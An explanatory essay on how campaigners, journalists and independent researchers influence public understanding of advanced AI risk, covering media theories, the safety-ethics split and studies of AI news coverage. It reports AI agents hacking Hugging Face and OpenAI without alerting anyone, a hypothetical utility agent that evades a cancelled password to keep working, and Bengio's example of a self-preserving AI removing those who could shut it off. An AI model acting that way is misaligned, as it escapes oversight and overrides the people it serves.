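# How civil society, journalists and independent researchers shape public understanding of advanced AI risk

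## Who warns the public about advanced AI, and what they can do

Advanced AI risk is the chance of severe, large-scale harm from highly capable artificial intelligence through misuse, accident or loss of human control. The few companies that build the most capable models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are called frontier developers. Their executives sometimes warn of the dangers, but much of what the public hears comes from campaign groups, journalists and independent researchers. None of these people can order a company to do anything, so any influence they have must come through voters, legislators, judges, or company executives who want to avoid bad press.

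### What the warnings are about

Misuse is probably the easiest danger to picture. In 2025, several developers added extra safeguards to new models because testing had not ruled out that the models could help a novice make a biological weapon. This example comes from the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

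Existential risk, the most extreme risk from advanced AI, is the risk that humanity goes extinct or permanently loses control of its future. The usual example involves superintelligence, AI that exceeds human ability across most or all intellectual tasks. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, Bengio describes a system that has acquired the goal of preserving itself, which would give it a reason to control or get rid of the people who might turn it off.

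The *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged that existing systems could not yet escape everyone's control with no clear way to regain it, but its evidence stops before December 2025. In summer 2026, swarms of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that act on computers with little supervision) hacked the software platform Hugging Face, and OpenAI itself, without alerting any human, according to Texas Public Radio's guide *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026). That is still far from a permanent loss of control, but it makes the report's judgement look dated.

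Immediate harms are those AI already causes or is close to causing, such as bias, job loss, fraud or injury to children. One example is hiring software that scores some applicants lower because it learned from an employer's prejudiced past decisions. Immediate harms and advanced AI risks partly overlap. Criminals already use AI in cyberattacks, so those attacks count as an immediate harm, but an attack that shut hospitals across a country would fall under advanced AI risk.

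### Campaigners, journalists and outside researchers

Civil society means voluntary associations independent of government and business: charities, campaign groups, unions, professional bodies. (Some writers stretch the term to cover academics and whistleblowers. The narrower sense is handier, since campaigners and researchers work differently and fail differently.)

Some campaign groups were founded to address AI or similar technologies. The Future of Life Institute, founded in 2014, works on risks from technology. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, combines research with advocacy. PauseAI, an activist group, wants developers to stop building more powerful models. The founder of its US branch spoke at a protest outside Anthropic's office in March 2026. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes a crowd of between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people,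 mostly men and nearly all white.

Older organisations have since taken up the subject, bringing their own members and grievances. They include Public Citizen, a consumer group that has lobbied for decades, and the Heat Initiative, which campaigns on children's safety online. Another, the environmental group Climate Defenders, joined a demonstration at Anthropic's Manhattan offices in November 2026, where police arrested five people. According to Tom's Guide's *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building*, the protesters feared that a crash in AI shares would bring down the economy, and their complaint had little to do with rogue machines.

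The news media include agencies such as Reuters and Agence France-Presse, whose copy other outlets reprint, as well as broadcasters such as Texas Public Radio and specialist publications such as Transformer. Reporters can obtain documents and persuade employees to talk. They also choose how to frame an issue, so stories about the same model can focus on jobs, children or extinction. The European AI & Society Fund's *Shaping the AI debate* cites research, which the fund supported, finding that industry representatives monopolise coverage of AI.

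Independent researchers are people or organizations that study AI companies' systems or conduct without working for those companies. AI Forensics, a European nonprofit, investigates the algorithms of large online platforms. The Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which the computer scientist Timnit Gebru founded after leaving Google in a dispute over a paper, studies how AI harms workers and minorities. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton use their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, to test claims made by the AI industry and the safety movement. Researchers vary in how independent they are, since they may depend on a company for access to its models or on a donor with a stake in the findings, and some academics also hold a post at a frontier developer.

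Civil society groups, journalists and independent researchers can publish, run tests and petition. *Trump Administration's Reckless AI Agenda*, by Beller, Branch and colleagues, promotes a Public Citizen petition asking Congress to put the public ahead of technology companies' profits. They can also try to mobilise voters. In early 2026 the Future of Life Institute began an $8 million advertising campaign in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina, as Agence France-Presse reported in TAG24's *Left, right, and faithful unite in coalition demanding human control over AI*.

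Nonprofits can also sue. In November 2026 Public Citizen, the Heat Initiative and two other nonprofits asked a San Francisco court to bar five companies from developing more advanced models. Their complaint quotes the companies' leaders on AI's potential to destroy civilisation, according to the Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. Only a judge can grant what they ask for, because such groups lack enforcement power, the legal authority to compel, fine, license or stop. They also have no right to enter a laboratory and inspect a model. Even a state's attorney general may have to ask a court. Florida's asked one in September 2026 to stop OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and the request was still pending two months later.

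Their influence also depends on the stage of a decision. *AI Governance* (2025), a report by the French think tank Renaissance Numérique on discussions among some 60 experts, divides public decisions into agenda-setting, drafting, validation (usually a vote), implementation and review. The participants thought civil society was strongest when an institution is setting its agenda, weak at the vote, and stronger again at review. This is the impression of practitioners rather than a measurement, but it fits the tools these groups have, since they can use a press conference to bring a subject to parliament's attention but can't vote on it.

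The same document includes a case that Renaissance Numérique presents as successful advocacy. In November 2023, AI Forensics and Amnesty International published an investigation of how TikTok's recommendation system might affect teenagers' health. Three months later, the European Commission, which has enforcement power, opened formal proceedings against TikTok. The investigation may well have prompted the Commission to act, but the order of events alone cannot establish that.

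### From a warning to a change in conduct

To judge whether a warning mattered, it helps to break its route into links and look at each separately.

| Link | Meaning | What would count as a change |
|---|---|---|
| Information | A finding or argument is public, in a form others can check | A published test, a leaked memo, a court filing |
| Attention | People outside the field come across it | News stories, audience figures |
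| Belief | They change their minds about whether the danger is real, how likely or how bad | Different answers in polls or experiments |
| Salience | They rank it as important compared with other issues | More people naming AI as a top problem |
| Law | A legislature, regulator or court takes a binding step | A statute, a fine, an injunction |
| Company conduct | A company builds, tests or sells differently from how it otherwise would have | A delayed release, a new safeguard, a dropped product |

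In a hypothetical case, two researchers test an AI agent that a company sells to water utilities for scheduling repairs. When they cancel the agent's password, it searches the utility's files, finds another and keeps working. The researchers conclude that a more capable version could lock out the engineers.

Independent researchers might never reach a finding about an AI agent. They have no right to examine it, and unless a utility lends them a copy, their warning can't go beyond the information they already have. Even if they get a copy and publish forty careful pages, newspapers could ignore the report because hacks are in the news every day and nobody got hurt.

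Narayanan and Kapoor write in AI as Normal Technology's *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?* that the agent hacks of summer 2026 produced only a smattering of headlines. They say the researcher Jacob Coxon got "orders of magnitude" more coverage that September when he resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Their comparison is an impression, not a count of articles, but it is useful because the hacks had already happened, while Coxon was making a prediction.

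Suppose a national paper does run the story about the water utility. Some readers assume that the company planted it to make the product look powerful, and they believe none of it. Others conclude that their tap water is unsafe, which the researchers never claimed. A third group understands and accepts the finding but still votes on the price of groceries. The warning has changed what they believe without making the issue a priority for them. This gap between belief and priority is wide in the United States. People there express a lot of concern about AI when a pollster raises it, but AI as Normal Technology reports that about half a percent of respondents in Gallup's polls name AI, or technology generally, as the most important issue.

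Even if enough voters care, companies may not change their conduct. A state senator might introduce a bill to require outside testing of any AI agent that a utility uses, and the bill might die in committee. If it passes, the company selling the agent might pay for the test, file the results and go on selling the same agent.

The links need not come in order. The company might fix the password fault the afternoon the researchers email it, without the public ever knowing. A lawsuit can use information to change the law without a shift in public opinion. Influence can also run in the other direction, as when a law that makes companies report accidents gives journalists new information. So a warning may work even if it fails with the public, and may get front-page coverage without changing what any company does.

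### Why the people giving the warnings disagree

The public hears at least two kinds of warning about advanced AI, from people who often distrust each other. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace the split between "AI safety" and "AI ethics" to separate intellectual traditions. AI safety began with writers such as Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argued that a superintelligence could be catastrophic unless people learned beforehand how to control it. Later researchers turned this concern into engineering problems, such as how to stop a system from collecting its reward without doing the task. Effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out where money and effort do the most good, supplied a moral case for protecting future generations. AI ethics grew out of critical theory, applied ethics and the social study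 of science. Its researchers study whom AI systems hurt when they are used and whose values they reflect.

The disagreement became public in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. DAIR (2023) replied three days later. The reply's signatories had written "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models. They argued that companies are already causing harm by exploiting workers, taking data without permission and concentrating power in a few hands. In their view, talk of "powerful digital minds" makes things worse because it leads the public to trust the products too much and shifts blame from the builders to the machine. They wanted regulation that makes companies disclose their training data and holds them accountable for their products' outputs. They also wanted the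 people affected, such as gig workers and the moderators who filter traumatic material, to have a say.

Margaret Mitchell, a co-author of the 2021 paper, made the moral point more sharply in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*: "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have." Noema's *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk* calls extinction by a rogue AI extremely unlikely, because such a system would run into many physical limits. On this view, work on tangible present problems would provide checkpoints against the extreme case even if preventing extinction were not a global priority.

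People on the other side start from an unsolved engineering problem. Bengio argues that nobody knows how to make an AI as capable as a human expert, let alone a superintelligence, behave reliably as its developers intend. Nobody knows when such a system will arrive either, and laws and treaties take years or decades to put in place, so anyone who waits for proof will act too late. Because all of humanity could be lost, he puts the burden of proof on those who say there is nothing to worry about. This argument needs only a small probability of disaster, which makes it hard to refute, but a sceptic would say it is too easy to apply to anything.

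Bengio says people have asked him to stop discussing catastrophe because the subject crowds out other concerns. He answers that democracies hold many discussions at once, and that nobody tells climate campaigners to keep quiet for the sake of child labourers. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, likewise presents the concerns as compatible in the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), noting that the public was not thinking about pandemics before COVID-19. Some engineers also complain that a demand for "justice" gives a programmer little to build, which Roytburg and Miller call the scoping argument.

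DAIR's charge of distraction has force if attention is scarce, but Bengio's reply is enough if people can worry about two things at once. Experiments are needed to settle which is true. The charge fits published research less well than one might expect, because most safety research seems to be about neither extinction nor the people AI already harms. *Whose Safety?* (2026) reviewed 2,182 AI safety papers and found that none named Black communities, which supports the ethics side's complaint of neglect, but only 28 of them (1.3%) dealt with catastrophic risk.

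Narayanan and Kapoor think the extinction warnings are sincere but mistaken. They worry that these warnings draw attention away from dangers backed by good evidence, such as a cascading failure of the internet, and say governments invest far too little in protecting against such a failure.

In academic work the two sides mostly ignore each other. Roytburg and Miller mapped co-authorship across 6,442 papers from twelve conferences and found that 83.1% of collaborations were between authors from the same camp. The camps are less distinct than this figure suggests, because they sorted papers by keyword and about half the authors with two or more papers had used the vocabulary of both. Open hostility is rarer than people assume. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, had a language model grade 3,536 papers on how far each engaged with the other side's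 positions. It classed 95.4% as not engaging at all and only 32 papers as attacks.

Campaigners have converged more than researchers have. In March 2026 the Future of Life Institute helped assemble a declaration of 34 principles for AI, whose signatories included Bengio, Public Citizen, the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck. According to TAG24, they called for labels on AI-generated content, a ban on legal personhood for AI systems, and criminal liability for executives whose products cause serious harm. People can support all of these measures without having a view on extinction.

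## Theories of influence without the power to enforce

Long before anyone campaigned about AI, political scientists and media researchers were studying how people without formal power influence those who have it. Five of their theories cover different steps between a warning and a change in conduct. These theories draw on cases that include an election, a proxy war, whaling and the ozone layer, so whether they hold for AI is an open question.

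### How an issue gets into the news and drops out

Agenda-setting theory says that news coverage affects which issues people consider important more than it affects what they think about those issues. The political scientist Bernard Cohen wrote in 1963 that the press is "stunningly successful in telling its readers what to think about". McCombs and Shaw tested the idea during the 1968 US presidential election in *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media*. They asked 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, to name the key issues, regardless of what the candidates were saying. They also sorted by subject the political stories that nine newspapers, magazines and television programmes ran over roughly the same weeks. The emphasis on each issue in the most prominent stories had a correlation of 0.967 with the voters' emphasis, where 1 would be a perfect match.

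That number is weak evidence of influence because the study covered only about five main issues and compared voters as a group with the media as a group during a few weeks of one campaign. Editors might also have been following their readers, although McCombs and Shaw point out that five of the nine outlets were national and none of the others came from Chapel Hill. They also tested whether voters notice only news about their own side, and found that in 18 of 24 comparisons voters' priorities were closer to the news as a whole than to news about their own side. Even so, they wrote that the correlations did not prove the theory.

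The theory predicts that when AI's dangers take up a larger share of the news for several months, more people will name AI as a top problem, even if nobody changes their mind about how dangerous it is. A long rise in coverage without a rise in the number of people naming AI would count against the theory. The test has to use AI's share of the news, because the number of AI stories could double while stories about war and grocery prices kept them off the front page.

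The economist Anthony Downs tried to explain why attention rarely lasts. Downs (1972), in *Up and down with ecology*, describes an "issue-attention cycle" with five stages:

1. A problem exists and alarms some experts, but the public has hardly noticed.
2. A dramatic event alarms the public, which is also confident that someone can fix the problem soon.
3. People learn what a fix would cost, and that many of them benefit from the arrangements that cause the problem.
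4. They become discouraged, frightened or bored, and usually another issue is just becoming exciting.
5. The problem gets less attention than at its peak, with occasional revivals.

The fifth stage differs from the first because the agencies and programmes that governments set up at the height of concern usually survive. Downs cites the Office of Economic Opportunity, created for the US government's "War on Poverty" in the 1960s, which was still running programmes after poverty had faded as a public issue. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (1985) tested part of this account and found that activity in government organisations peaks when public concern is greatest or just afterwards. Campaigners who want a new agency therefore have a fairly short time to get one.

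Downs thought a problem was likely to go through the cycle if it hurt only a minority, if a majority or a powerful minority benefited from its causes, and if it was not exciting in itself. AI fits the second condition well, since investors profit from it and many people use it. It fits the other two less well. Extinction would hurt everyone, although that harm is still only a possibility, and reporters keep getting new models to write about.

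If Downs's issue-attention cycle applies to AI, attention to its dangers will jump, fall while the dangers remain, and settle above its old level, and some new public bodies will outlast the excitement. Several years of steadily rising attention would contradict this, as would a fall back to the original level. Downs doesn't say how long any stage lasts, so someone who believes in the cycle can interpret almost any quiet month as its fourth stage, when public interest declines. He also thought that conditions are usually far worse before the public takes an interest than afterwards. The reverse may be true of AI, because the systems can become more capable while the public is losing interest.

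The third theory, indexing, concerns whose opinions get into the news. In 1990, Bennett, in *Toward a Theory of Press-State Relations in the United States*, proposed that journalists at leading outlets adjust the range of views they report to the range that officials are already expressing in mainstream government debate. Outsiders get a respectful hearing when powerful officials are saying similar things. At other times they tend to appear in stories about protests or lawbreaking, which put them in a bad light. (The arrests at Anthropic's Manhattan offices made a story of this kind.)

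His test was the New York Times's coverage of the contras, a rebel army that the Reagan administration supported against the government of Nicaragua. Two coders recorded 1,177 opinions on the policy in summaries of 2,148 articles and editorials from January 1983 to October 1986. Of the 889 opinions in news stories, 604 came from US government bodies and officials, and only 139 from Americans outside government. The House of Representatives had opposed military aid for years, but approved it in June 1986 after the White House campaigned against vulnerable members. Around the time of that vote, congressional opposition fell from 19% of the opinions in the news to 5%, and opposition on the paper's opinion pages fell to its lowest level. The public had not changed its mind, since polls throughout the dispute showed an average of nearly 60% against the policy.

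This evidence comes from one newspaper's coverage of one issue, and Bennett expected indexing to be strongest in areas such as military and foreign policy. *Revising the Indexing Hypothesis*, a study of coverage of a crisis over Libya, found that American journalists seemed to seek out foreign sources for views opposing the dominant policy. Similarly, an American reporter might quote a European regulator's criticism of AI companies when officials in Washington are united behind them.

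Indexing predicts that campaigners on AI will get serious coverage when officials disagree in public and lose it when officials agree, regardless of public opinion. Prominent, respectful coverage of campaigners while officials agree would refute it. Company executives complicate the prediction because they have more control over AI than most legislators do, and some of them issue warnings themselves. If reporters treat executives as officials, campaigners may get some of their coverage because of the people they are campaigning against.

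### Experts and campaigners

Experts can influence policy without going through the public. In *Introduction*, Haas (1992) defines an epistemic community as a network of professionals with recognised expertise in a subject that policymakers need to understand. Its members share values, beliefs about what causes the problem, standards for judging evidence, and a practical aim. They can gain influence when politicians, often after a shock, face a problem they don't understand and can't tell which policy would serve their interests. The politicians then ask the experts, who explain the causes and narrow the options. If the experts also get posts in ministries and international bodies, their influence can last.

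Unlike a pressure group, Haas says, members of an epistemic community would withdraw from the debate if new evidence undermined their beliefs about causes. In a dispute over whaling, for example, the scientists who studied whales were an epistemic community, while the whaling industry's managers and the environmentalists were interest groups. But a study in the same collection, on the economic settlement after the Second World War, found that experts could agree only on matters somewhat removed from the political dispute. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, adds that most later research looked at groups of scientists, one case at a time. Such research is better suited to explaining how experts succeed than to measuring how often they do.

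If the theory of epistemic communities holds for AI, governments will follow experts on narrow technical questions where the experts agree, especially after an accident, and mostly won't follow them on questions that divide them. Researchers who disagree about whether extinction is a serious possibility are not an epistemic community on that question, however eminent they are. They might become one on how to test whether a model helps people make biological weapons. It would count against the theory if governments ignored experts who agreed after a serious accident had happened, or if they adopted drastic measures on the advice of one faction.

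Campaign groups rarely have that kind of authority, so they need other methods. *Activists beyond Borders* (Keck and Sikkink, 1998) describes methods used by international networks of activists who share principles, such as human rights campaigners. Information politics means getting credible facts quickly to someone who can use them. Leverage politics means persuading a more powerful party to put pressure on the target. Accountability politics means holding the target to something it has already promised. The researchers in the water utility example could publish their findings, take them to the utility's insurer, or check whether the company that sells the agent had promised to test for the password fault.

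It follows that AI companies should change course more often when campaigners have a customer, insurer, investor or court on their side, or can quote a company's written promise, than when they have only publicity. If publicity alone worked as well, leverage and accountability would add nothing. The theory applies less well to AI where it relies on promises. Keck and Sikkink wrote mostly about governments, which find it awkward to back out of a treaty, whereas a company can quickly rewrite a voluntary policy. The nonprofits that sued five developers used a court as leverage, but the warnings they quoted from the companies' leaders were not promises to stop building AI.

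### When public opinion moves policy

Agenda-setting matters to campaigners largely because politicians pay attention to the public's priorities. In *Degrees of Democracy*, a study of three Western democracies, Soroka and Wlezien found that governments are more likely to respond to public opinion on salient issues. Politicians are unlikely to lose their seats for defying voters on an issue those voters rarely think about.

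*Democracy's Denominator* is less encouraging. It compared opinion data with hundreds of issues on the US national policy agenda between 1947 and 2000, and found little or no relationship between opinion and policy across the broad range of issues. It also examined whether studies that start from survey questions reach different conclusions from those that start from the policy agenda. A difference is plausible because pollsters tend to ask about issues already in the news, which are the ones on which politicians pay attention to public opinion.

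Both findings suggest that wide support for regulating AI will have little effect on law while few people rank the issue highly. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that elites and institutions decide the outcome when salience is low. The researchers expected this to favour the technology industry in the United States, and they conclude that campaigners must mobilise at least part of the public. But low salience can also let experts influence policy, as the epistemic communities theory would predict. For example, a technical testing rule might pass because few people are paying attention to it.

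### Does a speculative danger deserve the attention?

None of these theories says whether the public ought to pay attention to a danger that may never arrive. The philosopher Huw Price argues that it should. Price (2024), in *Big bang, low bar*, was responding to a 2023 editorial in the journal Nature that urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" and attend to present risks. His argument goes roughly like this:

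1. The worse a possible failure would be, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it.
2. When one kind of mistake costs much more than the other, the burden of proof should be unequal. An emergency room treats many people who turn out not to be having heart attacks, because sending home one who is would be worse.
3. A new technology has no record of accidents to learn from, so people have to rely on experts, including experts with unwelcome news.
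4. Many leading AI scientists say that the technology could threaten humanity's existence.
5. Wrongly dismissing them could cost everything, so anyone who wants to set the risk aside needs an extremely strong case.

To show how strong, he compares AI with flying. NASA's managers said they aimed for a 1 in 100,000 chance of losing a space shuttle, while engineers put the real chance at about 1 in 100. Challenger exploded in 1986, killing its crew of seven, after managers overruled engineers who had warned that its rubber seals would fail in the cold. Commercial airlines have about one serious accident per 10 million flights. Price takes that rate as a crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from a technology that could kill eight billion people.

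A calculation with invented numbers shows why the threshold is so low. The expected number of deaths is the probability of a disaster multiplied by the number of people it would kill.

| Illustrative disaster | Probability | Deaths if it happens | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted attack on hospitals | 1 in 10 | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Extinction | 1 in 100,000 | 8 billion | 80,000 |
| Extinction, if much less likely | 1 in 10 million | 8 billion | 800 |

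On these figures, extinction is the larger expected loss as long as its probability is above about 1 in 8 million. But publicity is useful only if it reduces the loss. Suppose it would halve the risk of the hospital attack, saving 500 expected lives. Cutting a 1 in 100,000 extinction risk by one percent would save 800, but cutting it by half a percent would save only 400. Nobody knows these percentages even roughly. The low threshold is therefore a good reason to investigate extinction risk, but it doesn't help much in deciding how much news coverage that risk should get. Price wants people to work on present and future risks together, partly because decisions about AI now will limit the choices available later.

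Michael Vermeer, who studies the security risks of new technologies at the research organisation RAND, objects to predictions that AI will cause human extinction. According to the L.A. Times' *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026), he calls them "prophecies" that people mistake for quantitative forecasts, because each depends on "critical untestable assumptions" about how events would unfold. In 2025, he and his colleagues examined three possible routes to extinction: nuclear weapons, engineered diseases and deliberate changes to the climate. They wrote that the threat "cannot be ruled out", but that all three routes required human action and that anyone attempting them would face serious obstacles.

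This objection is strong against precise numbers. During the warnings of September 2026, an Anthropic researcher put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at over 10%, a judgement that nobody could check against a record of past extinctions. The objection also weakens the third step of Price's argument. The Challenger engineers predicted the failure of a system they had designed. An AI scientist who predicts extinction must be right not only about software but also about governments, armies and biology, subjects on which the scientist may know no more than other educated people.

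Forecasts of catastrophe depend on untestable assumptions, but this doesn't show that the danger is too small to matter. Forecasts that humanity will be fine depend on untestable assumptions too, and saying that catastrophe "cannot be ruled out" is very different from putting its chance below 1 in 10 million. Price had already answered a similar complaint by saying that NASA had no large statistical trials to rely on either, and that people who must decide have to use the rough estimates they have. Some steps toward catastrophe can also be tested. Researchers can check whether an AI agent gets around its restrictions or hides what it is doing, and the agent hacks of summer 2026 provided evidence from outside the laboratory.

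A harder problem for Price is Pascal's mugging, in which someone gets whatever they want by threatening a large enough disaster, however unlikely. He replies that the probabilities experts give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. But Vermeer calls those estimates prophecies, so the reply works only for someone who already gives them some credit. On balance, Vermeer's objection is a good reason for journalists to report the assumptions behind a forecast along with the number, but not a good reason to avoid the subject.

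### The nuclear freeze and *The Day After*

In the early 1980s, American activists campaigned for a "freeze", under which the United States and the Soviet Union would stop testing, building and deploying nuclear weapons. Their campaign had the advantage of a famous television film, *The Day After*, about a nuclear attack on Kansas. ABC broadcast it on 20 November 1983 to around 100 million people.

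Trippenbach and colleagues list the film among works that raised the salience of an issue and mobilised the public, citing a 1989 study by the psychologists Schofield and Pavelchak as evidence. Audience research of this kind asked people, for example, how much they worried about nuclear war, whether they thought they could survive one and whether they intended to do anything about it. Polls from just before and after the broadcast found little change in opinions on nuclear policy. Agenda-setting theory would predict that the film affected salience more than opinion. It is hard to be sure that it did, because people chose whether to watch, and weeks of publicity had reached those who didn't.

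The effect on policy is even harder to find. The campaign's main success in Congress came before the broadcast, when the House passed a non-binding freeze resolution in May 1983. The Senate rejected the freeze that October. Within days of the broadcast, new American missiles began arriving in West Germany as planned, and a year later Ronald Reagan, who opposed the freeze, won 49 of the 50 states. In 1987 he signed a treaty with the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev that went further than a freeze in one respect, because it abolished a whole class of missiles. Campaigners may have made such a treaty more attractive to him, but Gorbachev's rise to power in 1985 is at least as good an explanation.

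The other theories also fit the freeze reasonably well. The campaign had prominent sponsors in Congress, so indexing would predict serious coverage. It had little leverage over a president who could ignore a non-binding resolution. Public interest faded after 1984 while thousands of warheads remained, as Downs would have expected. Experts had been influential earlier and with less publicity. A study in Haas's collection credits a community of specialists with framing the issues for nuclear arms control negotiations.

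Trippenbach and colleagues think the film is a poor guide to AI because people engage more easily with information they can connect to their own lives. The film's viewers had seen pictures of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and millions of people still remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War, but no one has experienced losing control of a superintelligence.

Nuclear weapons differed from AI in other ways. Governments owned them, and satellites could count many of the missile silos, while private companies own the most capable AI models and can copy them like any other software. Few viewers in 1983 would have felt the loss if warhead production had stopped, but a freeze on AI would affect tools that people use at work and companies in which they have invested their savings. AI campaigners have the advantage of recent incidents, since AI agents had already broken into real companies' computers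 by the end of summer 2026. Nobody used a nuclear weapon in war after 1945, so the freeze campaign had to rely on old photographs and a television drama.

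## What studies of news coverage found

Agenda-setting, the issue-attention cycle and indexing are theories about the news, so testing them requires measuring news coverage. The usual method is content analysis, in which researchers sort many articles into categories by fixed rules and count the articles in each. McCombs and Shaw's coders did this by hand in 1968. Recent studies of AI news cover tens of thousands of articles and rely on a language model for most of the reading.

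### How a content analysis works

Researchers begin by choosing the articles, usually with a keyword search of a news database. They then write a coding scheme, a list of categories with a definition of each. For example, an article about a chatbot that gave a teenager dangerous diet advice could go under harm to children, false information or over-reliance on machines, so the definitions must be clear enough for the coder to choose one.

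Next, two people code the same sample separately. If they often disagree, the definitions are probably too vague. A common measure of agreement is Krippendorff's alpha:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the coders did no better than chance.

When a language model codes the remaining articles, researchers check it against the human sample. Say the human coders put 100 statements under "existential risk". The model puts 120 there, of which 80 are among the humans' 100. Its precision is 80 ÷ 120, or 0.67, and its recall is 80 ÷ 100, or 0.80. The F1 score combines the two:

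F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) = 0.73

A perfect score would be 1. The model's count of statements about existential risk in the news would also be a fifth too high, at 120 where people found 100.

### Which dangers made the news

In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) studied English-language news from 27 countries published between January 2022 and October 2024. They started with more than 1.2 million links and kept those from national outlets that the website Media Bias/Fact Check had rated for political leaning. Paywalls and dead links ruled out about three quarters of these, leaving 42,853 articles. Using GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, they identified 16,312 that described some harm from AI.

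Two of the researchers coded 1,060 of these harms and agreed closely, with an alpha of 0.97. They had devised many of the categories themselves, so this shows that they shared an understanding of the definitions, but not that an outsider would share it. GPT-4o did much worse, with an average F1 of 0.60, and about 15% of its labels were plainly wrong. The researchers therefore reported only the six of twelve broad categories in which its recall was at least 0.7. An article could count in more than one category.

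| Category | Examples | Share of articles describing harm |
|---|---|---|
| Societal | Job losses, election misinformation | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related | Privacy violations, discrimination | 32.9% |
| Cognitive | Over-reliance on AI, damage to self-worth | 14.2% |
| Content safety | Child abuse images, help with making weapons | 8.3% |
| Existential | Extinction, loss of control leading to war | 7.2% |
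| Environmental | Energy and water use | 1.9% |

Existential risk therefore appeared in roughly 1,180 articles, less than 3% of all the AI articles the researchers retrieved, even though the period includes the 2023 open letter asking for a pause. Even allowing for GPT-4o's mistakes, the figures don't support the complaint that extinction was crowding everything else out of AI news. But they stop almost two years before September 2026, so they can't be used to defend what the press did then.

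Right-leaning outlets mentioned existential risk somewhat more often than left-leaning ones (9.1% of articles versus 6.8%) and environmental harm less often (0.7% versus 2.4%). Europe and the Middle East had the highest share of articles on existential risk, at 9.0%, compared with 6.7% in North America. In Oceania, the share among right-leaning outlets was 23.1%, but the sample had so few of these outlets that a handful of articles could account for it.

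The same three researchers looked more closely at six countries in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025). They used the same database and dates, so the two studies probably share many articles and shouldn't count as independent confirmation. This time they took their classification scheme from the MIT AI Risk Repository, which combines 56 earlier lists of AI risks into seven categories. GPT-4o performed far better with this scheme than with the earlier one, with an F1 score of 0.90. The analysis covered 12,385 articles describing harm.

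Socioeconomic and environmental harms appeared in 44.6% of the South African articles, 37.3% of the American ones and 25.1% of the Israeli ones. Misuse by criminals, propagandists and other malicious people was the leading subject in Britain (38.0%) and Australia (38.6%), and was least common in the United States (31.1%). Discrimination and toxic content ranged from 15.5% in India to 25.9% in Israel. The researchers suggest that apartheid's legacy and the conflicts in the Middle East may explain some of these differences, but they don't claim expertise in each country, and their method can't test this.

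In the United States, 43.1% of right-leaning outlets' articles covered misuse, against 36.2% on the left. For discrimination and toxic content the gap was wider, at 36.1% against 24.9%. A reader who saw only these numbers might conclude that conservative media worry more about racist algorithms. In fact, many of their stories were about AI discriminating against conservatives or showing America's founders as people of colour. Left-leaning outlets reported on mortgage software that turned down Black and other minority applicants, and on a pregnant woman whom police arrested after a facial recognition error. (The right-leaning sample was only about 460 articles.)

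A study's choice of categories can affect its results as much as its choice of articles. About 20% of the American articles came under "AI system safety, failures and limitations", roughly three times the North American share for existential risk (7%) in the 27-country study. The broader category includes extinction and loss of control, but also chatbots whose guardrails are easy to break. Left-leaning outlets mostly wrote about such ordinary failures, while right-leaning ones concentrated on catastrophe. Both figures come from the same research team, so campaigners and sceptics could each cite its work to support opposing claims about how much coverage existential risk receives.

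Earlier work found less of a partisan pattern. A British study by Roe and Perkins, cited by Allaham and colleagues, found no strong polarisation in headlines about ChatGPT and AI. According to Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*, the study also found that headlines in early 2023 focused on impending danger, and only 13% concerned helpful uses. This needn't conflict with the low figures for existential risk, because "danger" covers more than extinction and an editor can put an alarming headline on a measured article.

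### Whom reporters quote

In *An industry-led debate* (2018), Brennen, Howard and Nielsen examined 760 articles about AI from six British outlets. Nearly 60% were about a company's product, announcement or initiative. About a third of the articles' sources came from industry, almost twice the share from universities. These figures suggest that journalists were relying on companies long before executives began warning that AI could cause human extinction. They predate ChatGPT and several of today's campaign groups, so they can't show how often reporters now quote PauseAI or the Center for AI Safety.

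Samples of English-language news also miss most of what people in China read. *Contested Chinese Dreams of AI?* (Zeng, Chan and Schäfer, 2022) compared coverage in People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, with articles on the social media platform WeChat. It found a largely upbeat picture of AI's economic promise and little critical debate. Coverage in a state-controlled newspaper is better evidence of what officials want people to hear than of what journalists think is important. If warnings about AI became common in People's Daily, the most likely explanation would be that party leaders had changed their minds.

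### Articles are not readers

These studies give every story equal weight, regardless of how many people saw it. They also leave out much of what people see. For example, Coxon's resignation post drew more than 25 million views on X, according to Science and Culture's *Who Benefits from Apocalyptic Claims About AI?* (2026), but a search of newspaper sites would find only the articles about it.

The two 2025 studies also can't test the agenda-setting prediction. The researchers collected only articles that matched AI keywords, so they can't calculate AI's share of all news.

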